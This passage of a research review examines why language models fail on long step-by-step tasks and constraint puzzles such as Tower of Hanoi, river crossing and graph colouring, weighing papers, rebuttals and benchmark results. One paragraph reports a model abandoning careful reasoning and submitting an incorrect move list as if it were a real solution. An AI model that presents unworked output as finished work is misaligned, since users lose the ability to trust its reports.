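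The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. This raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on puzzles up to depth 10, but by only 1.6 points at depths 21 to 30 and 0.2 beyond 40.

To describe the decline, they modify the p$^L$ formula so that the error rate rises steadily with each step. If everything so far is right, step i goes wrong with probability e$_0$ + g·i/L, where e$_0$ is the starting error rate, g sets how fast errors grow, and L is a length scale in steps (no longer the length of the chain). Adding up the error rates over m steps gives an upper limit on the chance of a flawless chain:

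$$P(\text{no slips}) \le \exp\left(-m e_0 - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2L}\right)$$

For GPT-4o, they estimate e$_0$ = 0.02 and g/L = 0.001.

| Steps (m) | Constant part | Growing part | Limit | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.055 | 77% | 78% |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.465 | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.275 | 10% | 14% at depths 41–50, 7% beyond 50 |

The two parts contribute equally at about 40 steps. After that, most of the decline comes from the growth in the error rate.

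### Is the ceiling in the architecture?

Guo and colleagues argue that the error rate grows because attention spreads over more of the text as a chain gets longer, so the model has more trouble picking out the current state. They conclude that the evidence supports an architectural limit, which training would not be able to remove.

Their calculations show that attention's total capacity isn't the constraint. In a model of about the size they assume for GPT-4o, one layer of attention can carry up to roughly 18,400 bits, while specifying the order of 16 numbers takes about 44 bits. They suggest that the usable part of this capacity shrinks at each step. In five open models, attention did spread out as chains grew, but the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. They didn't measure the rest separately.

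The close match between the formula and GPT-4o's accuracy is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because the researchers chose e$_0$ and g/L to fit that same accuracy curve. A simpler formula with a constant error rate also comes fairly close. In the chains they examined, 3.1% of steps went wrong after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. A constant error rate of 3.1% gives an accuracy of 73% at 10 steps, 39% at 30 and 21% at 50. Accuracy reaches 50% at 22 steps, the same as GPT-4o's horizon. The error rate does seem to grow with depth, but most of the decline up to the horizon doesn't depend on that growth.

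The paper also reports, based on four open models, that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width. Two of the models each have figures that are hard to reconcile. If Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy is still 50% at depth 28, the paper's formula implies an average of at least about 36% on puzzles deeper than 20, but the reported average is 25%. Qwen-2.5-72B has the same problem. The researchers note that a rule based on parameter count fits the four horizons equally well.

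It's also unclear how much of the failure comes from tracking, because the model has to choose the swaps as well as follow them. Choosing is easy if it knows the right method, since swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the puzzle one step closer to a solution. But a model that doesn't apply this method consistently can wander or stop too soon. In a sample of 2,847 failures across all the paper's tasks, 21% came from declaring success too early and 11% from going round in circles. Deeper puzzles also tend to have more numbers to copy at each step, a problem the paper's other tasks avoid. One of those tasks fixes the number of possible states and only requires the model to follow a list of changes. GPT-4o's horizon on it was 21, so tracking alone can produce a similar decline.

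The paper says that extended reasoning causes the failures, but depth measures how many swaps a puzzle needs, so the experiment shows only that puzzles needing more swaps are harder. Showing that longer reasoning does harm would require varying its length on the same puzzle. The closest test was the prompt encouraging longer reasoning, which helped slightly.

The fine-tuning result is the best evidence for a ceiling. Training nearly halved Llama-3.1-8B's failures on shallow puzzles, from 13.5% to 7.3%. At depths 21 to 30, accuracy rose only from 28% to 29%. It would have reached about 51% if training had reduced the error rate by the same proportion at every depth. But the result comes from one small model fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Feng and colleagues used a million examples per task, and their three-layer transformers produced solutions of about 500 tokens almost without error.

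Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem also rules out a fixed ceiling for transformers in general, because a transformer with suitable weights could carry out this task at any depth. Models of a given size and training may still have a practical limit. The twelve models are a poor guide to where that limit is now, because they include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, the newest dates from November 2025, and o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort. GPT-5 had already gone far beyond 31 steps in 2025, with 2,176 additions, though that task was easier. The September 2026 models also stayed above chance on much longer StateBench swap lists, though their reasoning settings are unknown.

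Liao (2026) gives a more general argument for a limit in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*. Liao defines a model's decision advantage as the probability it gives to the correct conclusion minus the probability it gives to the opposite, and proves that this advantage shrinks exponentially along a single unbroken chain. The proof assumes that every step makes right and wrong lines of reasoning harder to tell apart by at least a fixed proportion, which Liao acknowledges is an idealisation that the paper doesn't derive. The result rests mostly on this assumption, which leaves open how fast the advantage declines. If it shrinks by one part in a million per step, a chain can run for hundreds of thousands of steps before the loss matters. The theorem also excludes backtracking and resets, and Liao concludes that in practice long reasoning should be divided into short segments.

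### A million steps, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by dividing the work. The error rate per move must be below about one in 1.5 million for even odds of a flawless run of that length. That is far lower than the rates implied for any of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

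MAKER makes each move a separate task and gives the model only the information it needs for that move, so earlier mistakes can't influence it. It asks the model for the same move several times, discards answers whose form suggests that something went wrong, and takes a vote among the rest.

Voting works so well because the chance that most answers are wrong falls quickly as more answers are added. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent. With a single answer per move, a million-move run will almost certainly contain a mistake. With a simple majority vote among seven answers per move, the run has about a 70% chance of being flawless, and with nine, about 99%. MAKER's voting rule differs in detail but relies on the same effect.

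The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If a position misleads the model the same way every time, all nine answers will be wrong. The system discards suspicious answers partly to catch these correlated errors, which the paper singles out.

Voting also helps less when each vote covers many steps. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote over whole turns only slightly increased the number of additions a model could do. Splitting the task comes first because each vote is then on a question that the model usually gets right.

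MAKER succeeds partly because its harness stores the exact position between calls, so the model never has to track it over a long text. The method also needs steps whose correct answer depends only on the current position. The Tower of Hanoi has a known rule for the next move, but in graph colouring with three colours there may be no way to tell which colour is right until many more points have been coloured. Voting would not catch the error if nine copies of a model agreed on a colour that leads to a dead end.

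## The accuracy collapse on scaled-up puzzles and the dispute over its cause

MAKER completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi because its harness stored the position and took a vote on every move. The best-known test of models without such help appears in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. Accuracy fell to about zero once puzzles passed a certain size, and the paper suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics replied within days of its June 2025 release that the test was faulty. The team published a revised version in November 2025 that drops some of the disputed results and adds new experiments.

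### Four puzzles that grow

| Puzzle | Task at size n | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2$^n$ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)$^2$ − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
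| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks, n blocks in all, as one stack in a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers mainly compared models that write long reasoning with closely related models that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model had tools. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator carried out the moves and accepted any legal route to the goal, but a single illegal move failed the whole answer.

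On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored near zero on large ones. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), but at only four checkers per colour (24 moves) and three actor-agent pairs (11 crossings).

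Two other findings drew a lot of attention. As puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they started to write less, with most of their token allowance unused. When the researchers put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models failed at about the same sizes as without it.

### Answers too long to write

Lawsen (2025) raised the first objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 12-disc solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000. No model could fit the 13-disc solution into 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

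However, the token limit doesn't explain the collapse itself. An eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the point directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten discs, and the model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. The pair struggled from four discs, and in most trials they moved discs back and forth legally without finishing.

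So the limit on answer length isn't the main cause. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues go further and attribute the collapse to the puzzle's complexity, but their experiment can't establish that. Splitting the answer into short pieces leaves the number of moves unchanged, and one mistake in any piece still makes the whole solution fail. To have a 50% chance of getting all 255 moves right, a model has to be about 99.7% accurate on each move.

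### Models that stop working

Lawsen's fallback argument is that models choose to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The June 2025 essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a more detailed reproduction. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote out an incorrect list of moves without reasoning about it.

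For Claude on this puzzle, that explains the shrinking reasoning more simply than a fundamental limit does. The essay calls the behaviour good judgment, which seems only partly right, because the model submitted a wrong answer in the requested format instead of declining the task. The length of the task also can't explain failures on puzzles with 11 river crossings or 24 checker moves.

Other critics blamed sampling, the partly random way models usually pick each token. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the likeliest token, and it solved no eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. Randomness therefore isn't the cause, but small errors could still be accumulating, because the likeliest token can be wrong.

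### River crossings with no solution

The objection about River Crossing is correct. The Apple team used a boat that holds three people for every puzzle with more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that size. The original paper counted those impossible puzzles as failures by the models. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and the team points out that most models had already failed at three pairs.

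Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable crossings, again with ten trials each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a boat with four places, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. No actor is separated from their agent, so every position is safe, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is across. The solution takes 197 crossings but requires no search and very little tracking. With three places, this routine fails because the boat holds only one complete pair and somebody has to bring it back. Pairs must split up, and most ways of splitting them break the rule.

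The rerun undermines one of Apple's remaining results. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with any solvable puzzle with a two-person boat, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested failed to solve.

### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

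Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one is little evidence that a model can reason through the steps. That seems right, but it also narrows their own claim. If a model can write the general method but can't follow it for 255 steps in a row, the failure is in execution and gives no reason to think the model misunderstands the puzzle.

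This also makes it less surprising that including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help with the Tower of Hanoi, since the models already knew it. To answer that point, Apple's revised paper reports the same test on Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm given there is a backtracking search that tries every legal move, continues from the new position, and goes back after a dead end. A model that follows it still has to do the whole search in text. The result can't show that models fail at "prescribed steps", because the instructions don't specify which move to make.

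### Long solutions and hard choices

Apple's researchers measured difficulty by the number of moves. Lawsen objects that this doesn't capture how hard each move is to find. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, but a short Blocks World puzzle may require a choice among many moves. Lawsen also says the original Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, which makes the puzzle NP-hard. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence that works.

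The distinction fits one of Apple's own results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly all five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but it went wrong around move 4 of the 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues answer that there are far fewer possible 11-move crossings than 255-move Hanoi solutions, and suggest that the crossing is rarer in training data. The comparison isn't convincing, because a model that knows the Hanoi rule doesn't need to search. Rarity in training data may well matter, but they didn't test that.

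Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the optimal strategy and asked for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few positions.

Voting doesn't help on such positions, so Pushkin and Abbé added a look-ahead. If several answers for the next move differ, the system has the model write out eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then votes on what those longer answers contain. The table shows the share of Checker Jumping runs that GPT-5.2 completed at low reasoning effort and without tools.

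| Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per move | With voting | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model almost always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers per colour but never the one with 15, so size alone can't explain the pattern. The model fails when the route passes through a position it consistently gets wrong, and larger puzzles have more positions where this can happen. The difficult positions differed a lot between models, so they aren't simply the hard parts of the puzzle.

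### Nine puzzles and six models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles. Each puzzle had five levels of difficulty, and some had more. The researchers tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and Qwen Plus, with thinking modes switched on where available. A program checked each answer. The researchers recorded a "collapse" when a model gave no complete, readable answer, and a "fail" when it gave one that broke the rules.

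| Puzzle | Levels all six solved | What happened above them |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 1–2 | At level 4, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed |
| Water jugs (measure an exact amount with two jugs) | 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and no model solved level 5 |
| Satisfiability (make every clause of a true-or-false formula hold) | 1–2 | Most failed or collapsed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to level 6 |
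| Graph colouring | 1–3, with few errors | Accuracy fell sharply at levels 4 and 5, with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro lasting longest |
| Rubik's Cube | 1–3 | Failures began at level 4, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Checker Jumping | None reported | Several collapsed at level 2, while GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | None reported | All but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro often collapsed from level 2 |
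| Sudoku | None | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved level 1, and no model solved a higher level |

The ninth puzzle, in which letters stand for digits in a sum, had moderate to high pass rates. Across all puzzles and levels, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. The other four models were well behind, and nearly half of Kimi K2's attempts ended in collapse. Utsho and colleagues describe the limits as common to current models, but the differences between models are too large to ignore. For example, GPT-5 Pro solved satisfiability problems three levels beyond the point where most of the other five began to fail.

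The individual entries are less reliable than the overall gap. The study doesn't report how many puzzles each level contains, so one lucky or unlucky puzzle may decide a result. Its published checking procedure for Checker Jumping also accepts a jump over any checker, although the rules allow jumps only over the other colour, so some of the solutions it passed may be invalid.

GPT-5 Pro failed every Sudoku above level 1, even though it handled the hardest satisfiability problems in the study and a Sudoku can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem. The grids may have been harder than those problems. But models also had to read and write each grid as a string of 81 characters, where one missing digit makes the answer wrong, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

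### Why a steep fall proves little

Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that matches familiar patterns should fail abruptly. They find abrupt failures and conclude that the models depend on brittle shortcuts.

Their own formulas support the opposite conclusion. For several of the puzzles, they estimate the chance of success as $p^L$, the formula for compounding errors from the previous section. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success.

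| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.5% accuracy per move | Success at 99.95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 98% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 11 | 2,047 | Below 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Below 0.01% | 13% |

A model that follows the right algorithm but gets one move in 200 wrong on average would solve most seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost no ten-disc ones. Its accuracy would drop sharply on a chart plotted by number of discs. The shape of the curve therefore isn't enough to tell whether a model is working carefully with rare slips or matching patterns.

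The position of the first mistake is more informative, and Apple's data show more than slips at a constant rate. An error rate high enough to put the first mistake in an eight-disc puzzle around move 40 would also spoil about half of all five-disc solutions, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got nearly all of those right. The same model made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the ten-disc puzzle, so the model failed on moves that it could make correctly in a smaller puzzle.

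The larger task changed how the model worked. Giving up on careful reasoning, as in the June 2025 reproduction, would produce such a change, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole change.

### A test with one-word answers

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline on a task that avoids several of the disputed features. The model gets a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and must decide whether the rules can produce a particular string. In an example from The Decoder, a sentence consists of part A followed by part B, and part A consists of symbol C followed by symbol D. The test grammars have many more rules. Several may fit the same stretch of the string, so the model may have to try different ways of dividing it while remembering what it has already matched.

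The answer is only yes or no, so a model can't fail by running out of room to write it. A string the rules can't produce is also a fair question, unlike a river crossing with no solution, because "no" is a valid answer. The task isn't NP-complete. Standard methods solve it in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the string's length.

Leading models in 2025 still fell to near chance as the grammars and strings became more complex, which makes it hard to blame the whole decline on Apple's choice of puzzles. But a model can guess right half the time on this test, and a correct "yes" comes with no derivation to check. The test also can't rule out that models cut their reasoning short on large grammars, since a short answer may still require a lot of work.

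### How far the threshold has moved

Accuracy falls as these puzzles grow, even when the puzzles are solvable and the answers fit within the output limit. But the size at which it collapses depends on the model and the setting. In 2025, the models Apple tested mostly failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers per colour. In 2026, GPT-5.2 completed every run with 16 per colour, but it was given the strategy, a fresh prompt for each move and look-ahead, so the improvement is only partly due to the model itself.

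Thresholds measured in discs make progress look small. A model with a tenth of the errors per move can handle only about three more discs, because those three discs make the solution eight times as long.

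## Graph colouring and constraint puzzles solved in text

The answer to a colouring puzzle with eight points takes eight short lines, while a solution to the 12-disc Tower of Hanoi takes about 41,000 tokens. If a model gets the colouring wrong, the mistake must therefore come from its search rather than the length of the answer. A search written out in text can fail in several ways.

| What the model has to do | How it can fail when colouring a network |
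|---|---|
| Read the constraints | It treats two points as linked when they aren't, or overlooks a link |
| Keep the partial colouring | It relies on a colour that it has since changed |
| Choose the next step | It picks a colour that a neighbour already has |
| Notice a dead end | It carries on although some point has no colour left |
| Return to the right choice | It changes a colour that had nothing to do with the problem |
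| Avoid repeating itself | It tries the same colours again from the same position |

The final answer rarely shows why a model failed. If a model answers "impossible" for a network that has a valid colouring, it may have misread a link, missed a branch of the search, or stopped searching too early.

### Small networks in early 2025

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, tested six models on colouring networks of four to eight points with two to four colours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B didn't write long reasoning, while o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did. The prompt listed every link and asked for a colouring or the word "Impossible". The models had no tools and made five attempts at each puzzle.

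To estimate how much search a network needs, the researchers ran a simple program on it 10,000 times. The program colours one point after another and stops at the first dead end. If the program usually succeeds, the puzzle needs little or no backtracking.

With eight points and four colours, the four models without long reasoning got more than 60% of the puzzles wrong wherever the program succeeded less than 90% of the time. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, got less than 20% wrong in every category. Their error rates rose on the networks where the program usually failed, from about 4.5% to 16% for o1-mini and from about 3% to 10.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Every model made some mistakes even with four points and two colours, where o1-mini, for example, got 3 of 315 attempts wrong.

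Heyman and Zylberberg concluded that reasoning models had improved more at working step by step than at exploring alternatives.

The wording of the problem also affected the results. The researchers presented the same networks as a maths problem, as cities joined by highways, and as friends who don't want to wear matching shirts. In the shirt version, Llama and Claude solved fewer of the colourable networks but recognised more of the impossible ones, while Gemini generally did better. Telling a model to give a colouring, instead of asking whether one exists, tended to make it worse at recognising impossible networks. None of these changes affects the search that a network requires, so some of the errors must depend on how a model processes the problem.

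### Links that the puzzle doesn't contain

Three months later, the same two researchers rejected their own explanation in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025). Networks that need more backtracking also tend to have more links, and their first study hadn't separated the two effects. When they compared networks with the same number of links (19 or 20), o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 tended to make fewer errors on the ones that needed more backtracking. They don't know why the pattern reversed, but the reversal is hard to reconcile with poor search being the main cause of errors.

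They found a different cause in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which sometimes mentioned links that weren't in the prompt. One of their example puzzles has eight points, numbered 0 to 7, with 21 links and four colours. Points 1, 2 and 3 all link to one another, so they need three different colours. Points 5 and 7 each link to all three, so both must take the fourth colour. This works because 5 and 7 don't link to each other. If a model adds a link between them, correct reasoning will lead it to the false conclusion that no colouring exists.

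The follow-up added o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 3 Mini Beta. For almost every model, most errors on the eight-point puzzles were false claims that the puzzle was impossible. Many of these answers included a false link that would have made the puzzle impossible: 33 of 39 for DeepSeek-R1 with the maths wording and 15 of 16 for Gemini with the shirts. The count was only 17 of 143 for Grok at low effort, so false links explain some models' errors better than others'.

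The most common false link was between the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7, or between George and Heather when the points had names. On networks with twelve points, it was between 10 and 11.

Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, so the researchers also ran a test that relied only on final answers. They generated 400 colourable networks with many links, each of which would become impossible to colour if at least one particular link were added, and 400 more in which a link between points 6 and 7 would have that effect. For almost all models and wordings, error rates rose from the original puzzles to the first new set, and again to the second. This is good evidence that false links cause errors. Renumbering the points of the same networks would have been a stricter test, because each puzzle's structure would have stayed the same.

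The problem predates reasoning models. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check finished colourings. It typically described two points of the same colour as linked when they were not.

Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may have trouble distinguishing the prompt from their own reasoning. If so, once a model has written down a false link, it is as likely to rely on it as on a real one. Models may also wrongly answer "impossible" more often because that answer, unlike a colouring, gives them nothing to check against the list of links.

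More reasoning effort removed nearly all of these errors. With the maths wording, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini Beta at high effort made no mistakes in 2,500 attempts each on the eight-point puzzles. With twelve points and six colours, their error rates were at most a few percent. The high error rates from February 2025 were therefore specific to particular models and settings, and were out of date by May.

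### Reading a board drawn in text

A list of links is easier to read than a board, where a model has to work out from the text which cells are adjacent. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with six kinds of grid puzzle, each at three levels of difficulty with 50 puzzles per level. The boards were mostly five cells wide at the easy level and ten at the hard level. Models had one attempt, up to 100,000 tokens and no code. GPT-5 Mini, at its highest reasoning effort, did best of the nine models tested.

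| Puzzle | Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | Join matching dots with paths that never cross and fill the board | 66% | 22% | 2% |
| Bridges | Connect numbered islands, giving each the right number of bridges | 90% | 72% | 44% |
| Loopy | Draw one closed loop that fits the number in each cell | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Galaxies | Divide the board into regions that look the same after a half turn | 58% | 0% | 0% |
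| Undead | Place monsters so that the right number is visible along each line, including in mirrors | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| Pattern | Fill in cells to match the run lengths given for each row and column | 92% | 90% | 44% |

GPT-5 Mini solved 24% of the hard puzzles overall, DeepSeek V3.2 10% and Gemini 3 Flash 9%. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models, though the paper calls all three frontier models. The scores don't measure what the strongest models could do in March 2026, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

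The boards in these tests were pictures drawn with keyboard characters. Tokens often span parts of two neighbouring cells, so two rows of the same width can have different numbers of tokens. That makes it harder for a model to work out which cells line up. The researchers also gave the models the same puzzles as comma-separated grids of numbers, which keep the cells apart. The table shows accuracy over all three levels, first with the pictures and then with the numbers.

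| Puzzle | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | 30% → 38% | 43% → 51% | 29% → 34% |
| Bridges | 69% → 81% | 58% → 95% | 74% → 91% |
| Loopy | 11% → 23% | 6% → 13% | 9% → 16% |
| Galaxies | 19% → 35% | 5% → 37% | 1% → 29% |
| Undead | 73% → 65% | 29% → 23% | 44% → 18% |
| Pattern | 75% → 53% | 66% → 69% | 53% → 44% |

The change eliminated nearly nine in ten of Gemini's failures on Bridges, although the puzzles were the same. Gemini's score on Galaxies also qualifies the finding that those puzzles are nearly unsolvable beyond the easy level. Solving every easy puzzle and no others would give a score of 33%. Gemini scored 37%, so it must have solved at least a few medium or hard puzzles. It had solved none of those from the picture.

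However, the numbers made Undead harder for all three models and Pattern harder for two of them. No single format is best, and a test that uses only one can underestimate a model on some puzzles.

### How much does reading the board explain?

Changing the format affects both how a model reads the starting board and everything it does afterwards. To separate these effects, the researchers kept the picture but let DeepSeek V3.2 make its moves through a program that stored the current position. The program could also report facts about that position, such as how many bridges each island still needed, but it never suggested a move or searched for a solution.

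On 50 hard Bridges puzzles, the model solved 40% without the program. When it could use the program to make moves but could request only an updated picture of the board, it solved 26%. When it could request numerical facts instead of a picture, it solved 46%, and adding facts about legal moves and connected islands raised this to 50%. So it was not enough for the program to store the position correctly if the model still had to read it from a picture.

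Maniparambil and colleagues conclude from these results and the change of format that the main bottleneck in Bridges is extracting constraints from the board rather than reasoning with them. The format results support this well. The results with the program are weaker evidence, because the rise from 40% to 50% is only five puzzles and could easily be chance. The model also failed half of the hard puzzles even when the program had extracted the constraints for it, so although reading the board explains many failures, a good part of the difficulty lies in the search itself.

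### Recognising a dead end and leaving it

A model that has read every constraint correctly must still notice when it is stuck and then decide what to undo. *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested these two skills separately on 500 half-finished positions from each of four kinds of puzzle. In the checking task, the model said whether a position could still lead to a solution. In the move task, the prompt included that answer, and the model had to take one step, either forward to a new position or back to the previous one.

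| Model | Colouring: checking | Colouring: moves | Sudoku: checking | Sudoku: moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 65% | 81% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 93% | 46% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 49% | 52% | 39% |

GPT-4o could barely do the checking task, on which guessing scores 50%. In Sudoku, it recognised only 6% of the dead ends and almost always answered that a position could still be solved. Such a model would keep filling in a grid that could no longer be solved. The two reasoning models were much better at checking than at choosing a move, and most models were better at moving forward than at backtracking. The most common mistake at a Sudoku dead end was returning to the wrong position, sometimes several steps too far back.

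The move scores probably exaggerate the problem. In the four-point example at the start, the person had to go back past the most recent choice because it had no alternative. A model that jumps back several steps may likewise be skipping choices that can't help, but this test counts the jump as an error. It also marks a model wrong for going back one step and immediately trying the next option, which any search has to do eventually. When o1 coloured whole networks without these restrictions, it succeeded 78% of the time, which would be hard if a third of its moves were real mistakes.

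The researchers found that o1 also misread clues on the checking task, where its most common type of error was misusing the information given. According to one clue, Joey's cake was not the $125 one, but o1 still gave him the $125 cake.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail. By April 2026, all six models that Utsho and colleagues tested made few errors when colouring networks at the first three levels of the test. The distinction between checking and moving is still useful, because a model can fail at either.

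### Errors inserted on purpose

To find out which mistakes cause failures, Maniparambil and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini label the mistakes in DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning. They then gave DeepSeek V3.2 about the first 15% of a correct solution, inserted one kind of mistake, and asked it to continue. For each kind of mistake, the table shows how often it appeared in 455 failed attempts at five of the puzzles, and the model's accuracy after the researchers inserted it. Each accuracy figure comes from about 300 puzzles.

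| Inserted mistake | Share of failed attempts | Accuracy on Bridges | Accuracy on Undead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 45% |
| Going over the same wrong moves again | 33% | 62% | 39% |
| A board that doesn't match the moves made | 18% | 58% | 33% |
| A move that breaks a rule | 4% | 56% | 33% |
| A wrong path from the first move | 32% | 45% | 33% |

Repeating wrong moves lowered scores by only four and six points, which is small enough to be chance, and the researchers regard repetition as a normal part of searching. A board that didn't match the moves clearly hurt performance only on Undead. The researchers suggest that the model can partly recover from this error by comparing the board with the list of moves. When a move breaks a rule, the list and the board still match, so the model can find the error only by checking the rules again.

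Of the mistakes tested on Bridges, the wrong path did the most damage, and its effect depended heavily on the size of the board. On easy boards, accuracy was 94% with the wrong path and 92% without it, so the model recovered completely. On medium boards it fell from 82% to 43%, and on hard ones from 32% to 8%. The model could recover from a bad start when there were few alternatives to consider, but usually not when there were many. The comparison with the other mistakes is uneven, however, because the wrong path replaced the whole opening, while the others changed only its last step or steps.

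The researchers rightly conclude that how often an error appears is a poor guide to how much harm it does, but explaining failures requires knowing both. Inserted rule violations were very harmful, but rule violations appeared in only 4% of failed attempts, so they can't account for many failures unless the labelling missed most cases. Committing to a wrong path was both common and harmful, so it is the better explanation.

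Giving up was the most common label, applied to 76% of failed attempts. DeepSeek V3.2 gave up after about 42,000 tokens on average, and never before about 22,000, although it was allowed 100,000. Maniparambil and colleagues treat giving up as a consequence of reasoning that had already gone wrong. When they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to backtrack from dead ends, the share of hard Bridges puzzles it solved fell from 40% to 28%.

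### When a puzzle needs more backtracking

Neither the number of points nor the width of a board shows how much search a puzzle needs. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, measured this with 1,000 logic puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has an occupant, a drink, a hobby and so on, and clues such as "the musician drinks tea" leave exactly one arrangement. With N houses and M kinds of attribute, there are

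$$(N!)^M$$

ways to fill the grid before using the clues. For three houses and three attributes, that is 216. For six of each, it is about 140,000 trillion.

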